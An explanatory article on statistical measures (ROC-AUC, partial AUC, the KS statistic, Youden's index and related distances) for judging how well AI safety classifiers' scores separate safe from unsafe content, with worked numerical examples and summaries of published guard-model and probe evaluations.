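# Measuring how well a safety classifier's scores separate safe from unsafe content: ROC-AUC, the KS statistic, the overlap coefficient, Jensen-Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance

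## Safety classifier scores and the two distributions they form

A safety classifier is a model that estimates whether a piece of text, either a user's prompt to an AI system or the system's response, is unsafe under a written policy. Developers of chat systems use these classifiers to block dangerous requests before they reach the main model or to withhold dangerous replies. The estimate is usually a number, called the score, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be unsafe.

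To test a classifier, developers run it on examples that people have already labelled safe or unsafe. The scores of the safe examples form one distribution and the scores of the unsafe examples form another. A good classifier gives mostly high scores to unsafe examples and mostly low scores to safe ones, so the two distributions barely overlap, whereas a useless classifier produces two distributions that look the same. Measures of how far apart the distributions are include the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the overlap coefficient, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance. These five measure different things, and they can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

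### Where the score comes from

Many current safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a safety verdict. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta. Its input contains a list of unsafe categories and a conversation, and its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe". Each of these words is a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces in one step. Before producing a token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the score.

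*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes how to compute a score from its guard model, which was fine-tuned from Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts. Such a model normally returns only a label. Exponentiating the log-probability of its first output token gives a probability p, and the score is p if the token is "unsafe" and 1 − p if it is "safe". For example, a log-probability of −0.105 gives p = 0.90, so the score is 0.90 if the token is "unsafe" and 0.10 if it is "safe". The subtraction treats "safe" and "unsafe" as the only possible tokens, so any probability on a third token makes the score of a prompt labelled "safe" slightly too high. This error should be very small for a model fine-tuned on this output format.

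Moderation services that predate guard models score each category of harm separately. OpenAI's Moderation API and the Perspective API give a probability for each category, and Inan and colleagues took the largest of these as the overall score. Microsoft's Azure service gives an integer from 0 to 6 for each category.

A linear probe scores a prompt without the language model generating any text. As the model processes the prompt, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, and the probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses the score w·x + b, where x is the standardised activation vector, w is a vector of weights learned from labelled prompts, and b is a constant. This score is the signed distance of x from the probe's decision boundary, multiplied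 by the length of w. It can be any real number, and at zero the probe's estimated probability of "unsafe" is one half. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version averages the weighted activations over all tokens of the prompt, then uses a logistic function to map the result to the range from 0 to 1. The paper compares the probes with a language model prompted to classify the same requests. That model returned only a decision, so it has one rate of correct flags and one rate of false alarms, but no graded scores on which to measure separation.

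Some developers ask a prompted language model, usually called a judge, for a graded rating. *Jagged Judges* (2026) contains a judge prompt with a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), and one that allows only "safe" or "unsafe". *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) lists judges with scales from 1 to 10. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) used three levels: safe, dual-use and unsafe. They gave six judges the same 300 queries about regulated advice and automated decisions. Gemma rated 13% of the queries safe and Llama rated 81% safe, so a rating depends on the judge as well as the text.

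These scores come in different units, and even a score between 0 and 1 may not be a reliable probability. If a classifier is calibrated, 90% of the examples it scores 0.9 are unsafe. Calibration is a different property from how well the scores separate safe from unsafe content.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives every prompt one of five scores, and we test it on 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. The scores are distributed as follows.

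| Score | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts | Safe, cumulative | Unsafe, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 30 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cumulative distribution of a class gives the share of its items that score at or below each value. At 0.5, this share is (50 + 25 + 15)/100 = 0.90 for the safe class and (5 + 10 + 20)/100 = 0.35 for the unsafe class. The cumulative share rises at lower scores for the safe class than for the unsafe class, as it should with a working classifier.

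With only five levels, the share of a class at each level fully describes the distribution. For scores that can take any value, statisticians use a density, which is a curve whose area between two values is the share of the class that scores between them. If each level stood for a band 0.2 wide, the safe class would have a density of 0.50/0.2 = 2.5 in the lowest band. A density can exceed 1 because only the area under the curve has to stay at or below 1.

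A threshold turns scores into decisions. The classifier flags every example that scores at or above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe examples that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe examples that it flags. At a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags 20 + 30 + 35 = 85 unsafe prompts and 15 + 8 + 2 = 25 safe ones, so TPR is 0.85 and FPR is 0.25. The other thresholds give these rates:

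| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| above 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both columns can be calculated from the cumulative distributions. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz, 2020), which covers the same problem for blood tests and other continuous measurements, gives each rate as 1 minus the cumulative distribution of its class at the threshold. When scores take separate levels, the cumulative distribution has to be evaluated at the level just below the threshold, because examples exactly at the threshold count as flagged. At a threshold of 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 for the unsafe class and 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for the safe class, as before.

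The ROC curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis as the threshold moves through all values. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from the Second World War, when engineers used the curve to assess how well radar operators told enemy aircraft from noise. In the worked example, the curve starts at (0, 0), passes through (0.02, 0.35), (0.10, 0.65), (0.25, 0.85) and (0.50, 0.95), and ends at (1, 1). If the two distributions were identical, TPR would equal FPR at every threshold and the curve would be the diagonal. If every unsafe item scored higher than every safe item, the curve would pass through the top left corner, where TPR is 1 and FPR is 0.

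Inácio and colleagues point out two properties of the curve that matter for comparing classifiers. First, transforming the scores without changing their order leaves the curve unchanged. Squaring the five levels gives 0.01, 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81, but the prompts keep the same ranking, so the points of the curve stay where they are. A probe, whose scores are distances, can therefore be compared with a guard model, whose scores are probabilities. Second, the curve does not depend on how common unsafe examples are, since each rate refers to one class only. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, does depend on it. At the threshold of 0.5, precision in the test set is 85 out of 110, or 77%. If only one prompt in ten were unsafe, the same classifier would flag 85 unsafe and 225 safe prompts out of every thousand, and precision would fall to 27%.

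### Why measure separation without a threshold

TPR and FPR depend on the chosen threshold as well as the classifier. The prompt classifier in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla, has two settings: a research profile that refuses prompts with an unsafe score of 0.43 or more, and a deployment profile that lowers the threshold to 0.35 to catch more unsafe prompts. Both profiles use the same scores, but their error rates differ. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on a validation set by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic had the most weight. An operator more worried about missed attacks could use the same probe with a lower threshold.

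This makes single-threshold comparisons hard to interpret. If classifier A has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR than classifier B, A may have better scores, or it may have a lower threshold. For example, Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen series, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, so testers must decide whether to count "controversial" as safe or unsafe. In tests by Chu and colleagues, counting it as unsafe improved the model's F1 score (an average of precision and TPR) but tripled its FPR.

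The same tests show what a threshold-free measure can add. On 665 held-out Taiwanese prompts, a fifth of them unsafe, Llama Guard 3 had a TPR of 0.564 and an FPR of 0.026 at the built-in threshold, while TWGuard had a TPR of 0.940 and an FPR of 0.002. These figures don't explain why Llama Guard 3 missed so many unsafe prompts. Its scores might separate the classes well but its threshold might be too high, in which case lowering the threshold would fix the problem without retraining. Chu and colleagues therefore also computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all thresholds. It was 0.654 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.970 for TWGuard, so most of the problem was in the scores themselves. Unlike the area under the ROC curve, this area changes with the share of unsafe examples in the test set.

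A classifier whose scores separate safe from unsafe content well can still be run at a poor threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models on both separation and threshold, and attributes the advantage of its own model, LLaDA-Guard, to a more usable score as well as a better ranking of unsafe examples. The advantage is small, with an overall F1 score of 84.91 against 84.83 for WildGuard.

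The five measures all compare the two score distributions without reference to a chosen threshold:

- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random unsafe example outscores a random safe one, with ties counting half.
- The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions.
- The overlap coefficient is the amount of probability mass that the two distributions share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical distributions.
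- The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that a score carries about the class of an example when both classes are equally likely.
- The first Wasserstein distance (W1) is the least average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other.

### Class separation and drift monitoring

Engineers also use several of these distances for drift monitoring, which compares the data used to train or test a classifier with the data it processes in deployment. A large distance between the safe and unsafe classes is desirable, but in drift monitoring it is a warning, because nobody has checked the classifier on data like the data it now processes. Unlike measuring class separation, drift monitoring doesn't require labels for the deployment data.

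*SafeML* (2020) is an early example from general machine learning safety that predates guard models for chat systems. During training, the developer records a statistical profile of each class from a trusted dataset. In operation, the system collects a buffer of unlabelled inputs and computes the distance between their distribution and the stored one, using the KS statistic, the Wasserstein distance or a related measure. The system keeps using the classifier if the distance is small, and switches to a fallback or alerts a person if it is large. A self-driving car, for instance, could prompt the driver to take over.

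The paper also estimates a classifier's accuracy from these distances, with mixed results. On a small artificial dataset with two features, a random forest had a worst-case accuracy of 0.996, and the KS statistic gave an estimate of 0.930. A linear classifier, which was unsuited to that dataset, had a worst-case accuracy of 0.508, barely better than guessing, but the KS estimate was 0.772. One of the combined distances gave an estimate of 0.986, so a small distance does not show that a classifier works.

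There is good reason to watch safety classifiers for drift. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one public test set, and at that threshold the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studies safety classifiers whose input vectors drift, and measures how much this drift lowers the AUC between toxic and safe examples.

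A drift distance can also rise when the classifier is working as before. In the worked example, half of the 200 prompts are unsafe, and 45% of the pooled scores are 0.3 or lower. If only one in ten prompts in live traffic is unsafe and each class keeps its old score distribution, that share rises to 69%. The KS statistic between the pooled test scores and the traffic scores is then 0.24, entirely because the mix of prompts has changed. Someone has to label a sample of the traffic to find out whether the mix of prompts or the classifier's scoring has changed.

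## ROC-AUC: how often an unsafe example outscores a safe one

AUC is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a random unsafe example outscores a random safe one, with ties counting half. AUC is 1 if every unsafe example outscores every safe one, and 0.5 if safe and unsafe scores have the same distribution. A value below 0.5 means safe examples tend to score higher. Some fields instead use the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1.

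### Computing AUC from pairs and from the curve

In the worked example, pairing each of the 100 unsafe prompts with each of the 100 safe ones gives 10,000 pairs. An unsafe prompt that scores 0.5 beats the 75 safe prompts at 0.1 and 0.3 and ties with the 15 at 0.5, which makes 82.5 wins. The same count for every level gives:

| Score | Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts below | Safe prompts tied | Wins, ties counting half |
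|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 5 × 25 = 125 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 50 | 25 | 10 × 62.5 = 625 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 75 | 15 | 20 × 82.5 = 1,650 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 90 | 8 | 30 × 94 = 2,820 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 98 | 2 | 35 × 99 = 3,465 |

The unsafe prompt scores higher in 8,130 of the 10,000 pairs and lower in 760, and the other 1,110 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives a total of 8,685, so AUC is 0.8685. Because there are so many ties, AUC would drop to 0.813 if they counted as losses and rise to 0.924 if they counted as wins. When ties count as half, a classifier that gives every prompt the same score gets 0.5, the value for no separation.

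Comparing every pair is slow for large test sets, so software usually works from ranks. It sorts all 200 scores from lowest to highest, gives tied scores their average rank, and adds up the unsafe prompts' ranks, which total 13,735 here. Subtracting 5,050, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, leaves 8,685 again. This is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which Henry Mann and Donald Whitney studied in 1947 as a test of whether one group tends to have larger values than another.

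To find the area, we join the points of the ROC curve with straight lines and cut the region below them into vertical strips. The area of each strip is its width times its average height.

| FPR range | Width | Average TPR | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.175 | 0.0035 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.500 | 0.0400 |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.750 | 0.1125 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.900 | 0.2250 |
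| 0.50 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.975 | 0.4875 |

The areas of the strips also add up to 0.8685, because each strip corresponds to one score level. When the threshold drops to 0.5, the classifier starts to flag the 15 safe prompts at that level, and FPR rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The strip's width, 0.15, is therefore the chance that a random safe prompt scores 0.5. Its average height, 0.75, is the share of unsafe prompts that score above 0.5 (0.65) plus half of the 0.20 that score exactly 0.5. Width times average height is the chance that a random safe prompt scores 0.5 and a random unsafe prompt outscores it, with ties counting half. Adding up the levels gives the chance that a random unsafe prompt outscores a random safe one, again with ties counting half, which is the probability definition of AUC.

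For continuous scores the sum becomes an integral. If S and U are the scores of a random safe and a random unsafe example, and f_S is the density of the safe class, then

AUC = ∫ TPR dFPR = ∫ P(U > t) f_S(t) dt = P(U > S).

Donald Bamber published this equality in 1975, and James Hanley and Barbara McNeil made it widely known in medicine with a 1982 radiology paper.

### Classifiers that give only a verdict

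If a classifier returns only "safe" or "unsafe", its ROC curve has a single point between the two corners. An unsafe example beats a safe one if the classifier flags the unsafe example alone, which has probability TPR × (1 − FPR). The two tie if the classifier flags both or neither, which has probability TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR). The probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie simplifies to

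AUC = ½(1 + TPR − FPR).

This is also the average of TPR and the share of safe examples that the classifier does not flag. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, use the formula to predict how well a language model can grade multiple-choice answers without an answer key. They assume that the model solves each question itself and approves any answer that matches its own. A model that solves 70% of four-option questions, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options, approves 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.80.

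In the worked example, keeping only the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 also gives ½(1 + 0.85 − 0.25) = 0.80, and the other thresholds give less. The drop from 0.8685 comes entirely from discarding the differences in score within each verdict, so it is unfair to compare the AUC of one classifier's verdicts with the AUC of another's graded scores. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3-1B both ways, once with its verdicts and once with a score computed from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". The graded score had the higher AUC on all six of the paper's toxicity and hate-speech benchmarks, including 0.838 against 0.623 on the Davidson benchmark. On a set of cybersecurity prompts, however, it had the lower AUC, 0.752 against 0.779.

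### Changes of scale and of class proportions

An order-preserving change to the scores doesn't change the ROC curve, so it doesn't change AUC either. We can also prove this directly by comparing pairs. Suppose we replace every score x with g(x), where g is strictly increasing. If an unsafe example's score u is higher than a safe example's score s, then g(u) > g(s). Lower scores likewise stay lower, and ties stay ties. Every pair keeps its result, so AUC stays the same. Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number and converting probabilities to log-odds are all strictly increasing changes, but rounding is not, because it can turn different scores into ties.

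*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) relies on this property when it uses AUC to compare how well six language models internally recognise dangerous requests. For each prompt, before the model writes a reply, the method estimates at every layer the 100 vocabulary tokens that the model is most ready to use in its coming text. It then counts how many are on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality, and sums the counts over all layers. The models have between 27 and 41 layers and different vocabularies, so a total that is high for one model may be low for another. AUC uses only the order of the totals within each model.

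The test set had 313 forbidden requests and 320 harmless prompts with alarming wording. AUC was 0.973 for Qwen3-4B, but only 0.593 for a version of the same model altered to remove its refusals. Prosvirnin and colleagues also measured the effect of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. With 8-bit weights, no model's AUC changed by more than 0.011. With 4-bit weights, the AUC of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell by 0.041 from 0.895, while that of the altered Qwen3-4B rose by 0.086. The raw totals can change with little effect on the ranking. For Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights, the ratio of safety words on dangerous prompts to those on harmless prompts fell by about 13%, but AUC fell by only 0.006.

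Prosvirnin and colleagues also describe their AUC as robust to changes in the word list. The proof above does not cover this, because a new word can raise the totals of some prompts more than others and so change their order. Models with similar AUCs can also behave differently. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B had AUCs of 0.975 and 0.979, but an automatic grader rated 2.2% of Gemma's replies to the forbidden requests as harmful and 6.7% of Qwen's.

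Like the ROC curve, AUC does not depend on the share of unsafe examples, provided that each class keeps its score distribution. Including every safe prompt ten times would multiply both the number of pairs and the number of wins by ten. For precision, which does depend on that share, Sameni (2026), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the formula

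precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where π is the share of unsafe examples.

Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, compared 18 metrics in simulations that varied the class proportions of a dataset on criminal reoffending. AUC varied the least, both in its values for individual models and in how it ranked them. Li counts this as an advantage, since the class proportions of a test set are not a property of the classifier. But this insensitivity to class proportions also means that a classifier with a high AUC can produce mostly false alarms when unsafe content is rare.

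### What the average hides

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, notes that AUC is also the average TPR when all FPRs count equally. Most of these FPRs are too high to be useful in practice. In the worked example, 0.4875 of the AUC of 0.8685 comes from the part of the curve where the classifier flags at least half of all safe prompts. The part with an FPR of 2% or less contributes 0.0035. If an operator can accept an FPR of at most 2%, the threshold has to be 0.9 and TPR is 0.35, so 65% of unsafe prompts get through despite an AUC of 0.87. An operator who needs a TPR of 95% has to flag half of the safe prompts.

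Many evaluations therefore report FPR at a fixed TPR, or the reverse, alongside AUC. Ganguly and colleagues give FPR at 95% TPR, which is the share of safe prompts that a classifier flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones. These are some of their results on the Davidson benchmark of hate speech and offensive language:

| Classifier | AUC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
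| DuoGuard | 0.895 | 0.617 |
| OpenAI Omni Moderation | 0.893 | 0.907 |
| PolyGuard | 0.879 | 0.222 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B, graded score | 0.838 | 0.657 |

The top three have nearly the same AUC, but at 95% TPR OpenAI's service flags about four times as many safe prompts as PolyGuard. T3, the classifier that Ganguly and colleagues propose, learns what ordinary safe prompts look like and flags any that differ. Its better version had an AUC of 0.991 and an FPR of 0.035 on this benchmark. However, the safe prompts came from collections of instructions for chatbots and the harmful texts from the benchmark, so differences in style may have made the two classes easier to separate.

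FPR at 95% TPR can be uninformative when a classifier gives only verdicts. Ganguly and colleagues use Llama Guard 3-1B's verdicts and report an FPR of 1.000 on all six toxicity benchmarks, because its TPR is too low and the only way to reach 95% is to flag everything. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, they instead report an FPR of 0.148, the lowest of all the classifiers, with an AUC of 0.8905. By the formula for verdicts, these two values imply a TPR of 0.929, which fits the F1 score in the same table. The 0.148 therefore seems to be the FPR at a TPR of about 93%, so it is not comparable with the other classifiers' values. DuoGuard and one version of T3 are safer to compare on OR-Bench. T3 has a lower AUC than DuoGuard (0.911 against 0.931) but a much better FPR (0.222 against 0.435).

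A classifier with a low AUC can be almost useless at a strict operating point. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, scored chatbot responses using embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. One score, the difference-of-means score, is a response's position along the direction from the average unsafe response to the average safe one. It is higher for responses that seem safer, the reverse of the convention used here. On BeaverTails, a dataset with human safety labels, this score had AUCs between 0.588 and 0.622 with four different embedding models. Kadadekar set the thresholds on validation data to accept at most 5% of unsafe responses. On the test data, they accepted at most 9.5% of safe responses. For flagging unsafe content, this means a TPR of about 95% and an FPR of at least 90%.

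A higher AUC did not always help at this operating point. With one embedding model, AUC was 0.533 for the prototype score and 0.588 for the difference-of-means score, but the share of safe BeaverTails responses accepted rose only from 8.2% to 8.4%. On another dataset, Aegis 2.0, the prototype score had AUCs between 0.358 and 0.405, so it ranked the classes the wrong way round. Reversing the score would turn 0.358 into 0.642. Kadadekar advises against this because the direction that works differs between datasets, and the tester would be choosing the direction after seeing the test labels.

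Because the AUC averages over all pairs, it can also reflect differences between prompts rather than between responses. Kadadekar found that scores computed from the prompt alone predicted whether BeaverTails responses were unsafe with AUCs of 0.679 to 0.731. Some prompts mostly lead to unsafe responses, so the prompt is enough to rank many pairs correctly. Among prompts with both safe and unsafe responses, the AUC of these scores fell to between 0.522 and 0.548. Chen and colleagues avoid a similar problem by forming pairs only from answers to the same question.

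### Partial AUC

When only low false positive rates are acceptable, the usual alternative to the full AUC is partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 up to a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.10, the worked example has a partial AUC of 0.0035 + 0.0400 = 0.0435. Dividing by 0.10 gives 0.435, the average TPR over that range. Donna McClish, who proposed partial AUC in 1989, also rescaled it so that chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Up to an FPR of 0.10, the area is 0.005 for chance and 0.10 for perfect separation, so the rescaled value is ½(1 + (0.0435 − 0.005)/(0.10 − 0.005)) = 0.70.

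The choice of limit can decide which classifier looks better. Suppose another classifier gives the same 200 prompts only three scores. It scores 50 safe and 20 unsafe prompts low, 48 safe and 20 unsafe prompts medium, and 2 safe and 60 unsafe prompts high. Its results compare with those of the five-level classifier from the worked example as follows:

| Measure | Five-level classifier | Three-level classifier |
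|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.869 | 0.792 |
| TPR at 2% FPR | 0.350 | 0.600 |
| Average TPR up to 10% FPR | 0.435 | 0.553 |
| Average TPR up to 25% FPR | 0.624 | 0.620 |

The three-level classifier is clearly better at low false positive rates, but its advantage disappears when the FPR limit rises to 25%. The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of just under 10%. Hand expects crossings to be common, because developers often compare slightly different versions of one classifier. He cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues in which a single classifier was best across the whole curve on only one of ten datasets. Partial AUC provides no rule for choosing the limit, so operators have to base it on their deployment, for instance on how many wrongly refused requests users will tolerate. Operators who must catch nearly all unsafe content can use a variant that sets a minimum TPR instead.

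### Hand's objection

Hand also makes a more fundamental objection, which applies even if ROC curves do not cross. He argues that using AUC to measure classification performance implicitly assumes different costs of error for different classifiers. Let c be the cost of missing an unsafe example as a share of the combined cost of one miss and one false alarm. If a miss is four times as costly as a false alarm, c is 0.8. The argument has six steps.

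1. The expected loss at a threshold is 2[c × π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − c) × (1 − π) × FPR]. The factor of 2 makes it equal to the ordinary error rate when both errors cost the same.
2. An operator who knows c picks the threshold with the lowest loss. At that threshold, the share of safe examples among those with that exact score equals c. With c = 0.8, it is worth flagging a score if at least one in five examples with that score is unsafe.
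3. A tester who does not know c can average this lowest loss over a distribution of plausible values of c.
4. Each value of c corresponds to a threshold, so a distribution of costs is also a distribution of thresholds. Which threshold goes with which cost depends on the classifier's score distributions.
5. If the thresholds follow the pooled distribution of safe and unsafe scores, the average loss is 4π(1 − π)(1 − AUC). Ranking classifiers by AUC on a given test set is then the same as ranking them by this loss.
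6. The pooled distribution differs between classifiers, and so does the distribution of costs that it implies. But how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm depends on the application, so it should be the same for every classifier.

The fifth step follows from the second. Let W(t) = π f_U(t) + (1 − π) f_S(t) be the pooled density, where f_U is the density of the unsafe class's scores. At the threshold t that minimizes the loss for a given c, c × W(t) equals (1 − π) f_S(t), and (1 − c) × W(t) equals π f_U(t). Averaging the loss over W therefore gives 2π(1 − π) times the sum of ∫(1 − TPR) f_S dt and ∫ FPR f_U dt. Each integral is the chance that a safe example outscores an unsafe one, which is 1 − AUC.

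The worked example shows what these implied costs look like. Its classes are equal in size, so the average loss is 1 − 0.8685 = 0.1315, and the weights are:

| Score | Weight (share of all prompts) | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 17.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 19% | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 18.5% | 0.06 |

For the three-level classifier, the weights are 35%, 34% and 31%, and the cost ratios are 2.5, 2.4 and 0.03. The AUC of the five-level classifier therefore gives more than a quarter of its weight to the case where a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, while the AUC of the three-level classifier gives it none. Hand proposes replacing the AUC with the H measure, which averages the lowest loss over the same fixed distribution of c for every classifier. By default, that distribution is centred on equal costs.

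Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept the mathematics but reject the assumption in the second step that operators always use the best threshold. An operator may not know the best threshold, and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They instead draw c uniformly between 0 and 1, and separately set the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen test example. With classes of equal size, the expected loss is then (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4, which is 0.316 in the worked example. It still falls linearly as AUC rises, but the distribution of costs is now the same for every classifier. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25, because many of the random thresholds are bad.

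The reply shows that one can interpret AUC as an average loss without changing the costs from one classifier to the next. But the operator it describes sets the threshold without regard to costs, which is unrealistic for a safety classifier. Kramár and colleagues, for example, chose the thresholds of their cyberattack probes by minimising a weighted sum of errors, which is much closer to Hand's assumption. Flach and colleagues point out that the objection does not apply to AUC as the probability that an unsafe example outscores a safe one, which involves no costs. In a follow-up, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend using what is known about the deployment to decide how to set the threshold, and then comparing the classifiers' expected losses. If the deployment has a fixed limit on false alarms, the classifier with the higher TPR at that limit is better.

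## The KS statistic and the overlap coefficient: the best single threshold and the shared mass

AUC averages over every threshold, while the KS statistic is the largest amount by which TPR exceeds FPR at any single threshold. The overlap coefficient (OVL) measures how much probability mass the safe and unsafe score distributions share, without using a threshold. Yet KS often equals 1 − OVL exactly. It is smaller only when some other rule based on the scores achieves a larger gap between TPR and FPR than any single threshold does.

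### The largest gap between the cumulative distributions

The KS statistic takes its name from Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Smirnov, who developed it in the 1930s. If F_S and F_U are the cumulative distributions of the safe and unsafe scores, then

KS = max |F_S(x) − F_U(x)|,

where x runs over all scores. In the worked example the gaps are:

| Score | Safe, cumulative | Unsafe, cumulative | Gap |
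|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The largest gap is 0.60, at a score of 0.3, so KS is 0.60. A classifier that flags everything above 0.3 has a threshold of 0.5, where TPR is 0.85 and FPR is 0.25, and the difference between them is also 0.60. The gap F_S − F_U equals TPR − FPR at every level because F_S is 1 − FPR and F_U is 1 − TPR.

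William Youden proposed TPR − FPR in 1950 as a rating for medical tests, and the largest value over all thresholds is now called Youden's index. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had published the same formula in 1884. *A novel nonparametric approach for estimating cut-offs in continuous risk indicators* describes the index as the largest vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal.

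KS and Youden's index are equal when unsafe examples tend to score higher, but KS uses the absolute value of the gap. Reversing the order of all the scores in the worked example would leave KS at 0.60 but lower AUC to 0.1315, and no threshold would give a TPR above the FPR. Testers therefore need to check the direction of the scores before they treat a high KS as a good result.

To compute KS, software sorts all the scores together and steps through them, updating the two cumulative shares. The calculation has no settings to choose. Like AUC, KS depends only on the order of the scores and not on the share of unsafe examples in the test set.

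Lenders have long used KS to measure how well a credit score separates borrowers who default from those who repay. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* covers the Pietra index, a close relative of KS, alongside the ROC curve. In language model research, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projects the activations for positive and negative examples of a behaviour onto one line and computes KS between the two sets of positions. A KS of 1 means that one set lies entirely to one side of the other.

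### What the best threshold assumes

The threshold that gives KS minimizes the sum of the miss rate (1 − TPR) and the FPR. In the worked example this sum is 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40, which is 1 − KS. Because the two rates are weighted equally, missing another 1% of the unsafe prompts counts as much as flagging another 1% of the safe ones. In live traffic, safe prompts usually far outnumber unsafe ones, so 1% of the safe prompts is many more prompts than 1% of the unsafe ones.

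*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* derives the relative cost of the two errors that this implies. Hand's expected loss weights the miss rate by c × π and the FPR by (1 − c)(1 − π), where c is the cost of a miss as a share of the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm, and π is the share of unsafe examples. These weights are equal when c = 1 − π. Using Youden's index therefore implies that a miss is 9 times as costly as a false alarm if one prompt in ten is unsafe, and 99 times as costly if one in a hundred is.

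Suppose the classifier from the worked example receives 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are unsafe. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 20 more unsafe prompts and flags 135 more safe ones, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 6.75 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it to 0.3 catches another 10 and flags another 225, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 22.5 times as bad. The threshold of 0.5 is best between those two ratios, a range that includes the implied ratio of 9. For an operator who considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, 0.7 is better.

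If only one prompt in a hundred were unsafe, the range would become 74 to 248. The KS threshold would still be 0.5, although the operator might weigh the two errors just as before. The note recommends that researchers state their cost ratio and derive the threshold from it. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* cites the statistician Margaret Pepe's condition that Youden's index suits tests whose false positives and false negatives are about equally serious. By the calculation above, that condition is enough only if the two classes are also about equally common.

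Two classifiers with nearly the same KS can have very different TPRs and FPRs at their best thresholds. The three-level classifier from the discussion of partial AUC has a KS of 0.58, almost as high as the 0.60 of the five-level one. But at its best threshold it has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.02, while the five-level classifier has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.25.

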